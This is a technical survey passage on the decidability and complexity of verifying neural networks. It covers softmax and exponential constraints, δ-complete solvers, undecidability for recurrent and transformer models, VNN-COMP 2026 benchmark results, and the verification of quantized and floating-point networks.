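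With two classes, by contrast, a threshold on the probability gives a linear condition with one irrational constant, because softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between the scores. Suppose that we apply a sigmoid to the score s of the original ReLU network and require the result to exceed 0.7 throughout the ball. Then s must exceed ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847, a constant that a solver can compute to any required precision. The lowest score is 1 − 4ε, so the requirement holds for ε up to about 0.038.

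With three classes, the first class has a probability above 0.7 exactly when

exp(s2 − s1) + exp(s3 − s1) < 3/7

No linear condition on the scores is equivalent to this. If s1 leads both other scores by 2, its probability is 0.79. If it leads them by 0.5 and 3.5, its probability is 0.61, although the leads add up to 4 in both cases.

The requirement is still decidable on a ball with flat sides if the rest of the network uses only ReLUs. The left side of the inequality is a convex function of the scores, so its maximum over each region where the network is affine is at a corner, and the corners have rational coordinates. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, a sum of exponentials of rational numbers can be rational only if all the exponents are 0, in which case the sum is an integer. The left side therefore never equals 3/7 at a corner, and a program can check the inequality there by computing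 enough digits.

Attention layers use softmax in the middle of the network, where its exact values matter. Softmax turns the attention scores into weights for averaging a value from each position in the input. Suppose two positions have the values 10 and −20. Scores of 1 and 0 give the weights 0.73 and 0.27 and an average of about 1.9. Scores of 0.5 and 0 rank the positions the same way but give an average of about −1.3.

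Theoretical work often replaces softmax with "hard" attention, which selects only the position with the highest score, or averages over all positions that tie for it. This removes the exponentials, so for a fixed number of positions the verification problem is polynomial and therefore decidable. However, a proof about hard attention does not necessarily hold for the softmax network that people deploy.

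### Answers with a tolerance

A δ-complete procedure accepts a small error in exchange for a guarantee that it will finish. The user chooses a positive number δ, and the procedure gives one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the original constraints have no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the constraints have a solution if each of them is relaxed by δ.

Solvers such as dReal split the variables' ranges into boxes and discard boxes using interval bounds, much like the input splitting described earlier. The solver returns δ-sat if it cannot discard a box so small that the functions in the constraints vary by less than the tolerance across it. The search ends because a bounded region splits into only finitely many boxes of that size.

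When the solver searches for a counterexample, "unsat" proves robustness, while "δ-sat" is inconclusive. At ε = 0.4 the sigmoid network is robust, but its lowest score is about 0.00085. With δ = 0.001, the solver may return "δ-sat" because the relaxed condition s ≤ 0.001 has a solution. With δ = 0.00001, it must return "unsat".

A user can keep reducing δ and, between runs, test finer and finer grids of rational inputs. If the lowest score is above 0, a run will eventually prove robustness. If the lowest score is below 0, a grid will eventually include a counterexample. The process can go on forever only if the lowest score is exactly 0.

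A network that outputs σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1 always outputs 0, so the claim that its output is never negative is true. But "δ-sat" is a correct answer for every δ, because the relaxation accepts any output below δ as a counterexample, instead of only outputs below 0. The substitution X = exp(x) proves the claim, since X/(1 + X) + 1/(1 + X) = 1. Exact ties like this would be rare at the edge of a ball in a trained classifier, but claims that two networks are equal, or that a network is symmetric, require them.

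Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, use dReal to check how far a network's answers can move when its parameters change slightly. One of their examples is a single neuron that estimates a cat's sex from its height H and weight W:

σ(−3.515 + 0.0758·H + 1.181·W), with "male" from 0.5 upwards

For H = 10 and W = 3, the output is about 0.69. If each of the three parameters may change by up to 0.05, the value entering the sigmoid stays between 0.09 and 1.49, so the answer remains "male". This check is linear, but finding how far the output can move requires the exponential. The output can fall by about 0.165, so the solver can prove a limit of 0.17 on the change if δ is small enough, but it can never prove a limit of 0.16.

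Murthy and colleagues justify the tolerance by saying that first-order formulas over the reals are undecidable. This is true for the full set of functions that dReal accepts, which includes sine, but false for polynomials alone. Whether it is true when exponentials are added to polynomials is an open question.

Verisig, a tool by Ivanov and colleagues, uses differential equations to reach δ-decidability. The function g(t) = σ(t·z) equals 1/2 at t = 0 and σ(z) at t = 1, and its derivative is z·g·(1 − g). The sigmoid's value σ(z) is therefore the solution at t = 1 of a polynomial differential equation. Verisig converts the network into a hybrid system, a model that switches between several sets of differential equations. Each layer becomes one stage, with two variables per neuron. Verisig can then connect the network to a model of the car or drone that the network controls and analyse both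 together.

An earlier result shows that reachability in such hybrid systems is δ-decidable, and Ivanov and colleagues cite it in a remark to support their approach. They measured scalability with another tool, Flow*, which computes a region that encloses all reachable states, so those measurements do not test the δ-guarantee.

### Recurrent networks

So far, every network has had a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one item at a time. After each item, a layer computes a new vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the item.

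The emptiness problem is to decide whether a given recurrent network classifies any sequence as positive. Bollig proves that the problem is undecidable even if the items come from a finite alphabet and the hidden state uses only ReLUs. If we fix the length of the sequence, we can write out the recurrent network's steps as an ordinary feed-forward network, so the undecidability comes entirely from the unlimited length.

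The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each letter of an alphabet has a first and a second binary word, and the problem is to decide whether there is a sequence of letters for which joining the first words gives the same string as joining the second words. For example, if A has the words 1 and 11, and B has the words 11 and 1, then the sequence AB gives 111 both times.

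A hidden state can store each text as a binary fraction with the latest digit first. Appending a digit d changes the stored value p to p/2 + d/2, which is an affine operation:

| Sequence so far | First text | Stored value | Second text | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.75 |
| AB | 111 | 0.875 | 111 | 0.875 |

If every word starts with 1, which we can always arrange, the stored values p and p′ are equal exactly when the texts are.

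Bollig carries out these updates with a probabilistic automaton, which chooses its next state at random, and then builds a recurrent network that tracks the probability of each state. All letters share the same weights, so the network has separate neurons for each letter, and after each letter a bias of −1 switches off the neurons that belong to other letters. The automaton accepts with probability P = (1 + p − p′)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when the texts agree. Since P·(1 − P) is at most 1/4, with equality only at P = 1/2, a second automaton turns this equality into a test of whether P·(1 − P) is at least 1/4.

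A program can still try all sequences in order of length and will find a positive one if one exists, but no program can always detect when none exists.

The proof depends on a hidden state that can store arbitrarily many digits. One of Bollig's exercises replaces the ReLUs in the hidden layer with step functions, which output only 0 or 1. With n neurons, the hidden state can then take at most 2^n values after the first step, so the network is a finite automaton and emptiness is decidable.

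### Applying one small network again and again

Undecidability does not require a sequence of inputs either. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study whether repeatedly applying a ReLU network to its own output ever takes some point in a given box to a point in a target box. The network has four inputs between 0 and 1, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer. The same kind of question arises when a controller steers the same system at every time step.

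The network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Two of the four numbers store the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position, using the same base-4 code with digits 1 and 3 as the earlier proof for networks with one input. The second also stores the machine's internal state, and a third is working memory. Reading a digit and moving past it is an affine operation. For example, removing the first digit of 0.331 (61/64) gives 4·61/64 − 3 = 13/16, which is 0.31 in base 4.

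Most points in the starting box are not valid codes, and no ReLU network can first convert them to valid ones, because every continuous map from a box to the valid codes is constant. The fourth number therefore works as an alarm. At each step, the network evaluates this function at four times the stored value:

```
err(x) = ReLU(3 − x − ReLU(5 − 2x − ReLU(2 − x + ReLU(1 − x))))
```

The function is 0 when x is between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive elsewhere between 0 and 4. It gives 0 for 61/64 and 0.4 for 0.6, whose first digit is 2. The fourth number keeps the largest error so far, and the target box requires it to be 0.

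The complexity of deciding the question depends on how the limit T on the number of steps is written. If T is written in unary, as T strokes, the problem description is at least as long as the number of steps. If T is written in binary, a description of the same length allows exponentially many steps, and the problem becomes complete for NEXP, the class like NP but with exponential instead of polynomial time.

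| Limit on steps | Exact answer, ReLU, width 4 | Lowest output to within less than 1/4, ReLU, width 4 | Tolerant answer, smooth activations, width 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete | NEXP-hard | open |
| none | undecidable | undecidable | not covered |

The last column covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common activations, but the theorem does not cover softmax or attention. In the tolerant problem, the answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is allowed in between. This version is NP-complete when the number of steps is written in unary, so tolerance removes the obstacle that exponentials pose. Unlimited steps are still an obstacle, because the middle column remains undecidable in the last row.

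The simulation must be exact because each move along the tape multiplies any error by 4, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after five moves. Bournez and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that iterated networks which never increase the distance between two points are easier to verify when the number of steps is bounded, because such networks cannot magnify digits this way.

### Transformer encoders and graph networks

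A transformer encoder also reads sequences of any length, but its attention layers process all positions at once. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that, for the encoders theorists usually study, it is undecidable whether a given encoder accepts at least one input.

Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable, even though the input can still have any length. Sälzer and colleagues attribute this to the limits that such arithmetic places on attention. For example, an average over a million positions gives each a weight of one millionth, which a short number format rounds to 0. The problem remains hard, with some versions NEXP-hard and others solvable within NEXP. Bollig's 2026 notes describe general positive decidability results for transformers as still unexplored, but this 2024 result is a positive one for encoders with fixed-width numbers.

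Limiting the input length also helps. If the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, there are only finitely many inputs up to a given length. But if the question is whether small real-valued changes to the token vectors can alter the result, softmax attention brings back the problem of the exponential function even at a fixed length.

Graph neural networks take a graph, such as a molecule or a social network, and update the vector at each node using the vectors of its neighbours. Isac and colleagues cite a proof by Sälzer and Lange that verification is undecidable for some of these networks. The input graph can be arbitrarily large, so it can serve the same role as the input sequence of a recurrent network.

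A limit on the number of neighbours restores decidability when the network classifies single nodes and uses only ReLUs and sums. After three rounds of updates, a node's class depends only on the nodes at most three steps away. If each node has at most four neighbours, at most 53 nodes are that close, counting the node itself, so only finitely many neighbourhoods are possible. For each one, the graph network reduces to an ordinary ReLU network, which a complete solver can check. The argument fails for networks that classify whole graphs, because their output depends on every node. Fixed-width numbers are another possible restriction for graph networks.

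## Solver experiments

A complete procedure always finishes but may take centuries, so only timed runs can show which problems it solves in a practical amount of time. Researchers also run solvers on networks for which nobody has proved them complete.

### Quantified arithmetic without networks

Reynolds and colleagues implemented counterexample-guided instantiation in CVC4 for linear real and linear integer arithmetic. They report that CVC4 outperformed theorem provers and other SMT solvers on standardized benchmarks. The instantiation loop often ended after only a few instances, so it rarely came near its theoretical worst case.

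These benchmarks come from model checking, static analysis and synthesis, and none concerns a neural network. The good results may not carry over to trigger patches, where every search in the loop would itself be a hard verification query. The annual VNN-COMP competition has no results on such questions because its query format cannot express them. The measurements below therefore cover only universal properties.

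### How the competition works

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest edition, held in July 2026. The competition had 13 solvers and 3,618 instances, each instance consisting of one network, one query and one time limit. The regular track contains 3,373 of these instances in 24 benchmarks. The extended track contains six benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to include.

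The organizers ran every solver on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Most teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a 24 GB Nvidia A10G graphics card. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which average between 20 seconds and an hour per instance, depending on the benchmark.

A correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one scores −150. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" scores 0.

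### Results on the regular track

α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound solver that builds on the bound propagation of Xu and colleagues, won in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the previous edition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

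Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances (92.1%) with no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant based on a language model. PyRAT solved 79.4% and NeuralSAT 78.2%.

These shares depend heavily on which instances people submitted. Almost a third of the instances come from SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without SafeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share is 90.9%. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks are harder than a random sample would be, because their proposers removed images that simple bound propagation could verify.

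The table gives the winner's results on ten of the benchmarks. Some limits are averages, calculated from the benchmark's total time.

| Benchmark | Nonlinear parts | Parameters | Limit | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | ReLU | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA images | ReLU | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
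| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | ReLU | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | ReLU, max pooling | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | sign, max pooling | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Distribution shift | ReLU, sigmoid | 0.3–0.9 million | 300 s | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Power flow | ReLU, sigmoid, squares, sine, cosine | 4,000–680,000 | 600 s | 62 | 6 | 1 |
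| Vision transformers | attention with softmax | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters in a network poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the VGG-16 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

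Many instances can be solved without splitting cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, first looks for a counterexample with a standard attack and then tries bound propagation, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It ran without a graphics card, which probably accounts for some of the gap, but splitting still seems to matter far more for proving a property than for refuting one.

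The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 random 3SAT formulas translated into networks, much as in the hardness proofs. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and half are satisfiable. Four solvers answered all of them correctly, given about 100 seconds for each. This is consistent with NP-hardness, because random formulas of this size are small for a modern SAT solver.

### Wrong answers

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When solvers disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must produce it, and the organizers run the network on that input. If the counterexample is valid, they penalize every solver that answered UNSAT. They also penalize a solver if its counterexample is missing or invalid.

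| Solver | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

A solver can be penalized even when its verdict is correct. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT received 86 of its penalties on SafeNLP, where it solved 963 of the 1,080 instances but totaled −3,270 points, which counts as a score of 0.

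A wrong UNSAT answer also goes unpenalized unless another solver finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, optimizes from the most promising ones and answers UNSAT if all the outputs it has computed stay within the limits. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but on ACAS Xu it received credit for 115 proofs and 42 counterexamples, with no penalty. On a benchmark of image generators it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other solver, and two penalties.

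The developers of α,β-CROWN contributed SoundnessBench to catch such errors. Its networks contain counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the benchmark's 60 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 59 and was penalized on the remaining one, its only penalty in the regular track. Without that penalty, it would have placed first on the benchmark.

Rounding causes a different problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's constraints by a small amount, so one solver could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If its output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the solver still gets its 10 points, but the organizers do not use the counterexample against solvers that answered UNSAT.

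Two solvers can both earn points for opposite answers on the same instance. The extended track has a benchmark of 50 instances about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which covers all 50 instances. PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so the organizers must have credited each of them with a counterexample on at least one instance where they also credited α,β-CROWN with a proof.

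Ladner and colleagues list proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term requirement. Certificates like Picid's would let the organizers check these answers without waiting for another solver to refute them.

### Smooth activations and attention

Instances with sigmoids can still be easy to solve. Six solvers solved all 72 distribution-shift instances, in which a network distorts a handwritten digit and a classifier has to recognize the result. The power-flow benchmark is harder. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid and then use sines and cosines to compute how far the prediction violates physical constraints. The proposers built this computation into the networks because the query format has no trigonometric functions. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40, so the results depend much more on the solver than they do for ACAS Xu.

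Solvers that are complete for ReLU networks are often incomplete for networks with smooth activations. One example is Marabou, which came second in the 2023 competition and first among solvers that use no graphics card. According to Wu and colleagues, its complete procedure covers only piecewise-linear constraints. For sigmoid and tanh, it uses linear approximations, which it can refine step by step.

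Attention is harder still, even in simplified form. The two vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads each. Their designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization but kept softmax. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

Another solver, ACT, received credit for all 200, but there is little independent evidence that its answers were correct. The benchmark's proposers had already removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound solvers. A program that always answered UNSAT would probably have scored as well. On the distribution-shift benchmark, where other solvers found eight counterexamples, ACT found one and received seven penalties.

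### ACAS Xu, then and now

The 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, were the test case for Reluplex in 2017. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Ladner and colleagues write that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45, not counting start-up. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, as these solvers ran on machines with graphics cards. SuperSimple's bound propagation and attack now solve 92 of the 186 without any splitting.

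### Properties that compare two runs

No benchmark in the competition is labelled as global robustness. The closest are two new benchmarks in the extended track, "isomorphic ACAS Xu" and "monotonic ACAS Xu", with 50 instances each and about 100 seconds per instance. Both exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. The organizers had not received descriptions of either benchmark when they published the results. Judging by their names, the first probably compares two similar networks and the second two inputs to the same network.

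| Solver | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: refuted | Monotonic: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |

Every instance in the monotonicity benchmark has a counterexample, so the benchmark doesn't measure how hard monotonicity is to prove. The other benchmark requires proofs, and only α,β-CROWN completed all of them.

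An ordinary ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The TinyImageNet network in the local robustness tests has nearly 300 times as many, and VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many. Global robustness is tested on such small networks partly because the query needs a second copy of the network, and partly because it covers a whole region of inputs. A local query covers only a small ball, in which many ReLUs are always on or always off. In our small network with ε = 0.2, only one ReLU is undecided in the ball around (1, 1). For a global query over a region with the origin in its interior, all four ReLUs in the two copies are undecided.

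An older benchmark, NN4Sys, also compares pairs of inputs. Some of its networks estimate how many database entries match a request, and a larger input should never give a smaller estimate. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121. The networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters. The published totals combine these monotonicity checks with simpler checks on one input at a time, so they don't show that solvers can compare two runs of the largest networks.

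### What a timeout can mean

While preparing a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The solver timed out on 2,994 of them (5%). For one training set and perturbation size, widening the network raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3%. For a larger perturbation, widening it made almost no difference.

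The way a network is written also affects the running time. ReluSplitter, another benchmark, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more undecided ReLUs. We can do this to the small network at ε = 0.2. The value z1 entering the first ReLU lies between 1.6 and 2.4, so that ReLU is always on. Now replace its output with

2 + ReLU(z1 − 2) − ReLU(2 − z1)

This still equals z1 throughout the ball, so the network's behaviour there is unchanged, but both new ReLUs are undecided. Together with the second neuron, they give eight on/off patterns to consider instead of two.

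The rule for choosing splits also affects running time, so an instance that times out under one rule may finish under another. Li and colleagues added their rule to α,β-CROWN and reported smaller search trees and shorter running times on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

Verification can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 GB. Bound propagation on a network with this layer needed 26.8 GB on one graphics card. Splitting the weights and the calculation between two cards reduced this to 13.5 GB per card, but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. On one six-layer network, they differed from the single-card bounds by up to 792.

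A second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the solver needs it. The bounds stay identical to the last bit, and peak memory falls by 34–39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for a large CIFAR-100 network on two 48 GB cards. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory holds the adjustable α values for individual neurons, which this method does not split.

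In their early runs, the two-card version had an apparent 27-fold advantage because a setting made the single-card version process larger batches, so the two versions were not doing the same work. The advantage disappeared after they forced both to process the same number of cases per round.

These timeouts are not evidence of undecidability. The traffic-sign networks use only affine maps, the sign function and max pooling, so linear real arithmetic can express their robustness and a complete procedure exists. Yet no solver proved any of the 45 instances robust, and even the winner left nine unresolved. The power-flow networks contain sines, cosines and sigmoids, which put them outside every fragment discussed so far that has a decidability proof, yet α,β-CROWN solved all but one instance.

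Despite those successes, the solver is still incomplete for such networks, because branch and bound can fail when the worst output lies exactly at the limit, as with the earlier claim that σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1 is never negative. On every interval, however short, linear lower bounds for the two sigmoids sum to slightly less than 1, so a solver that relies on them can keep splitting forever.

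## Networks in finite-precision arithmetic

Most of the proofs so far concern a function over the real numbers, but a deployed program rounds the result of almost every operation and so computes a slightly different function. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) treats these functions as different interpretations of one network. The same weights give one function over the reals, another in 32-bit floating point and a third in 8-bit integers, and a property can hold for one of them and fail for another.

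### How rounding flips a class

Just above 1, 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart. At ε = 0.2499, the small network's lowest score over the reals is 0.0004, at the corner (1.2499, 0.7501). If a sensor delivers this input with many digits, the program rounds it to the nearest 16-bit numbers, 1.25 and 0.75. The hidden neurons then give 2 and 0.5, the score is exactly 0, and the class is negative. The proof over the reals is correct, but the program still changes the class of an input in the ball.

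This failure occurs only if the conversion counts as part of the network, because (1.25, 0.75) lies just outside the ball. If the claim covers only inputs that are already 16-bit numbers, the worst corner is about (1.2490, 0.7505), where the exact score is 0.0024. The rounding errors in the network's own additions are too small to reduce that score to 0, so the network classifies every 16-bit input in the ball as positive.

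Rounding can also remove a counterexample. Suppose the condition is s ≥ 0 and ε = 0.2501. The real-valued network violates the condition at the corner, where its score is −0.0004, but no 16-bit input in the ball has a negative score.

Rounding can make the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), fall as x rises, which never happens over the reals. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a 32-bit example in which the output is 0.9375 at 15 and 0.93749994 at an input about 0.000003 higher. Floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below, so adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up, and the denominator grows by more than the numerator. A network with a single SoftSign neuron would therefore fail a monotonicity requirement that a proof over the reals had confirmed.

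### Verdicts that did not carry over

Such failures also occur in networks that a verifier has approved. Henzinger and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that change the class in the floating-point program even though a verifier had proved the real-valued network robust against such changes. They also cite an earlier paper by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner about a network that meets its specification at some precisions and violates it at others. The same discrepancy occurred in networks found in practice.

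The opposite error, a counterexample that stops working, causes a false alarm, which is less dangerous than a false proof. It appeared when the software-level study translated two older competition benchmarks into C and reran the published counterexamples on the C programs. The violation remained in 206 of 208 cases. In the other two, none of the 11 available counterexamples still worked, although others might exist.

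### Encoding the rounding itself

A bit-exact encoding avoids the mismatch by describing the operations that the deployed network performs. In a quantized network, which stores its numbers as short whole numbers, Henzinger and colleagues describe each neuron in three steps:

```
sum:    t = w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b
round:  u = t / 2^k, rounded down
clamp:  y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, u))
```

The numbers k and N are fixed for each neuron. The last step is a ReLU with an upper limit, which keeps the output within N bits.

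When the number format has a fixed width and the network has a fixed number of input coordinates, there are only finitely many possible inputs, so a program can run the network on all of them. For the small network in 16-bit floating point at ε = 0.2, each of the two coordinates has 614 possible values, which makes 376,996 inputs. The same approach decides formulas with any pattern of quantifiers, because each variable has finitely many values.

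In finite-precision arithmetic, decidability does not depend on which operations a network uses. Multiplying whole numbers leads to undecidable problems only if the numbers can grow without limit. Division is a finite table that must include an entry for division by zero. An 8-bit sigmoid is a list of 256 outputs, so verifying a network that uses one does not require solving Tarski's problem.

Finite precision also makes exact ties checkable, though the answer may differ from the one over the reals. Over the reals, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1 always outputs 0, but δ-complete solvers cannot prove this. If a table stores each sigmoid value rounded down to a multiple of 1/256, then σ(1) is 187/256 and σ(−1) is 68/256, so the network outputs −1/256 at x = 1. Trying every input would find this counterexample to the claim that the output is never negative.

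Trying every input soon becomes impossible. If each of 784 pixels can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^784 images, or about 10^374. Solvers instead use bit-blasting, which turns the arithmetic into a formula with one true/false variable per bit, and pass the formula to a SAT solver.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the output condition may use bitwise operations. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. It includes NP and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. For real-valued ReLU networks with linear conditions, however, deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP.

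The proof translates formulas with true/false variables and alternating quantifiers into networks. For example, the formula "for all A there exists B such that A and B differ" is true because B can be the opposite of A. This can be expressed without quantifiers by writing the two possible values of A side by side as the string 01. A rule for choosing B is then also a two-bit string, with one bit for each value of A.

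One part of the network always outputs 01, and another outputs a string for B that depends on the input. The output condition requires the two strings to differ at every position. The string 10 for B satisfies this condition, so the formula is true.

With k "for all" variables, each string needs 2^k bits, which is 1,048,576 for k = 20. The network's description stays short because the theorem allows widths to be written in binary, and a width of 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits. But a single input to this network is exponentially longer than the description, so it can no longer serve as a short certificate.

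This difficulty comes from combining the output condition with the network. Without the network, deciding whether any strings satisfy the condition is NP-complete, even when bit widths are written in binary, because bitwise operations treat each position separately. The network's arithmetic connects the positions, which lets it produce the patterns used in the proof. Henzinger and colleagues show that the full problem is in NEXP but leave its exact complexity class open.

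The theorem does not explain why 6-bit or 8-bit networks are slow to verify. If a network's description must be at least as long as the numbers it uses, an input is short enough to check in polynomial time by running the network on it. The search for a counterexample is then in NP, as it is for real-valued networks. The proof also uses bitwise conditions, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge can express more than the linear comparisons in ordinary specifications.

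The shape of the rounded activation explains the difficulty more directly. A ReLU has two linear pieces, but its rounded and clamped version is a staircase with up to 2^N steps. Fixing an on/off pattern therefore no longer leaves a linear program, so methods that work well for real-valued networks lose their main advantage.

### Making the formulas smaller

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the work in three ways, two of which rely on computing an interval for each neuron beforehand:

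- If the interval shows that a neuron's sum is never positive, the formula can state that its output is 0 and leave out the other cases. The upper limit of the activation allows a similar simplification.
- The interval also shows how many bits each sum needs. Without it, a neuron with 784 inputs in a 6-bit network would need 23 bits to rule out overflow.
- The formula can reuse multiplications. For example, 6x is 3x shifted by one binary place.

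The result was tested on a 6-bit handwritten-digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, using the bit-vector solver Boolector. The baseline was the older encoding with the same SAT solver.

| Radius of the ball | Solved by the baseline | Solved with all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 |

The median running time fell by a factor of about 560 and the mean by a factor of about 44. The paper's claim of a thousandfold speed-up fits a comparison with the older encoding and an older SAT solver, where the median fell by a factor of about 1,760, but part of that gain comes from replacing the solver. All these figures exclude runs that timed out, so the baseline's times come mostly from the easiest instances.

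Nearly all of the improvement comes from simplifying the activations. The solver settled 318 instances with all three changes, 315 without the reduced bit widths, and 316 without the reuse of multiplications. Without the simplified activations, it settled only 88, fewer than the baseline's 115. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the other two changes create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the fast local search that Boolector tries first.

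### Graphs of any size

Fixed-width numbers can keep verification decidable for graph neural networks, as they can for transformer encoders, even when the input has no size limit. The earlier argument for decidability relied on each node's class depending only on nodes a few steps away. With a global readout, a node's class can depend on the whole graph, because the readout sums a value from every node and makes the total available to each one.

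*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that verification remains decidable for graph neural networks with readout if they use fixed-width numbers. The proof sorts nodes into kinds according to the values of all the quantities the network computes at each node, including the sum over its neighbours and the total over the graph. Ten 8-bit quantities allow at most 2^80 kinds, however large the graph is.

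The procedure then searches for a number of nodes of each kind, and for connections between the kinds, that produce all the required sums. The proof assumes saturating arithmetic, in which a sum beyond the largest number stays at a special top value instead of wrapping around. The resulting formula is exponentially long and can be solved in nondeterministic polynomial time in its length, so the problem is in NEXP.

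Chernobrovkin and colleagues also prove that the problem is NEXP-hard, so no fundamentally faster method exists. NEXP is known to be larger than NP, so these problems do not all have short certificates. Without the readout, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The difficulty then comes from graphs with exponentially many nodes, not from very wide numbers, since the theorem applies only when the description is at least as long as the numbers. If the number of nodes is limited and the description is at least as long as that limit, a graph is a short certificate and the problem is NP-complete.

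The proof also assumes that the program adds the neighbours' values in a fixed order, sorted by size. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order may give a different result, which the proof doesn't cover.

To test the bounded version, Chernobrovkin and colleagues translated trained graph networks into C and gave them to ESBMC, a verifier for C programs. The choice of activation determined whether this was possible:

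| Activation | Can the solver encode it? |
|---|---|
| ReLU, ReLU6, truncated ReLU, leaky ReLU | yes, exactly |
| a smooth bounded function without exponentials | yes, with nonlinear constraints |
| sigmoid, ELU | only approximately |
| GELU, SiLU, softplus | no |

The decidability theorem covers all of these activations, since each can be written as a finite table at a fixed bit width. The restriction exists because the solver has no efficient encoding for exponentials.

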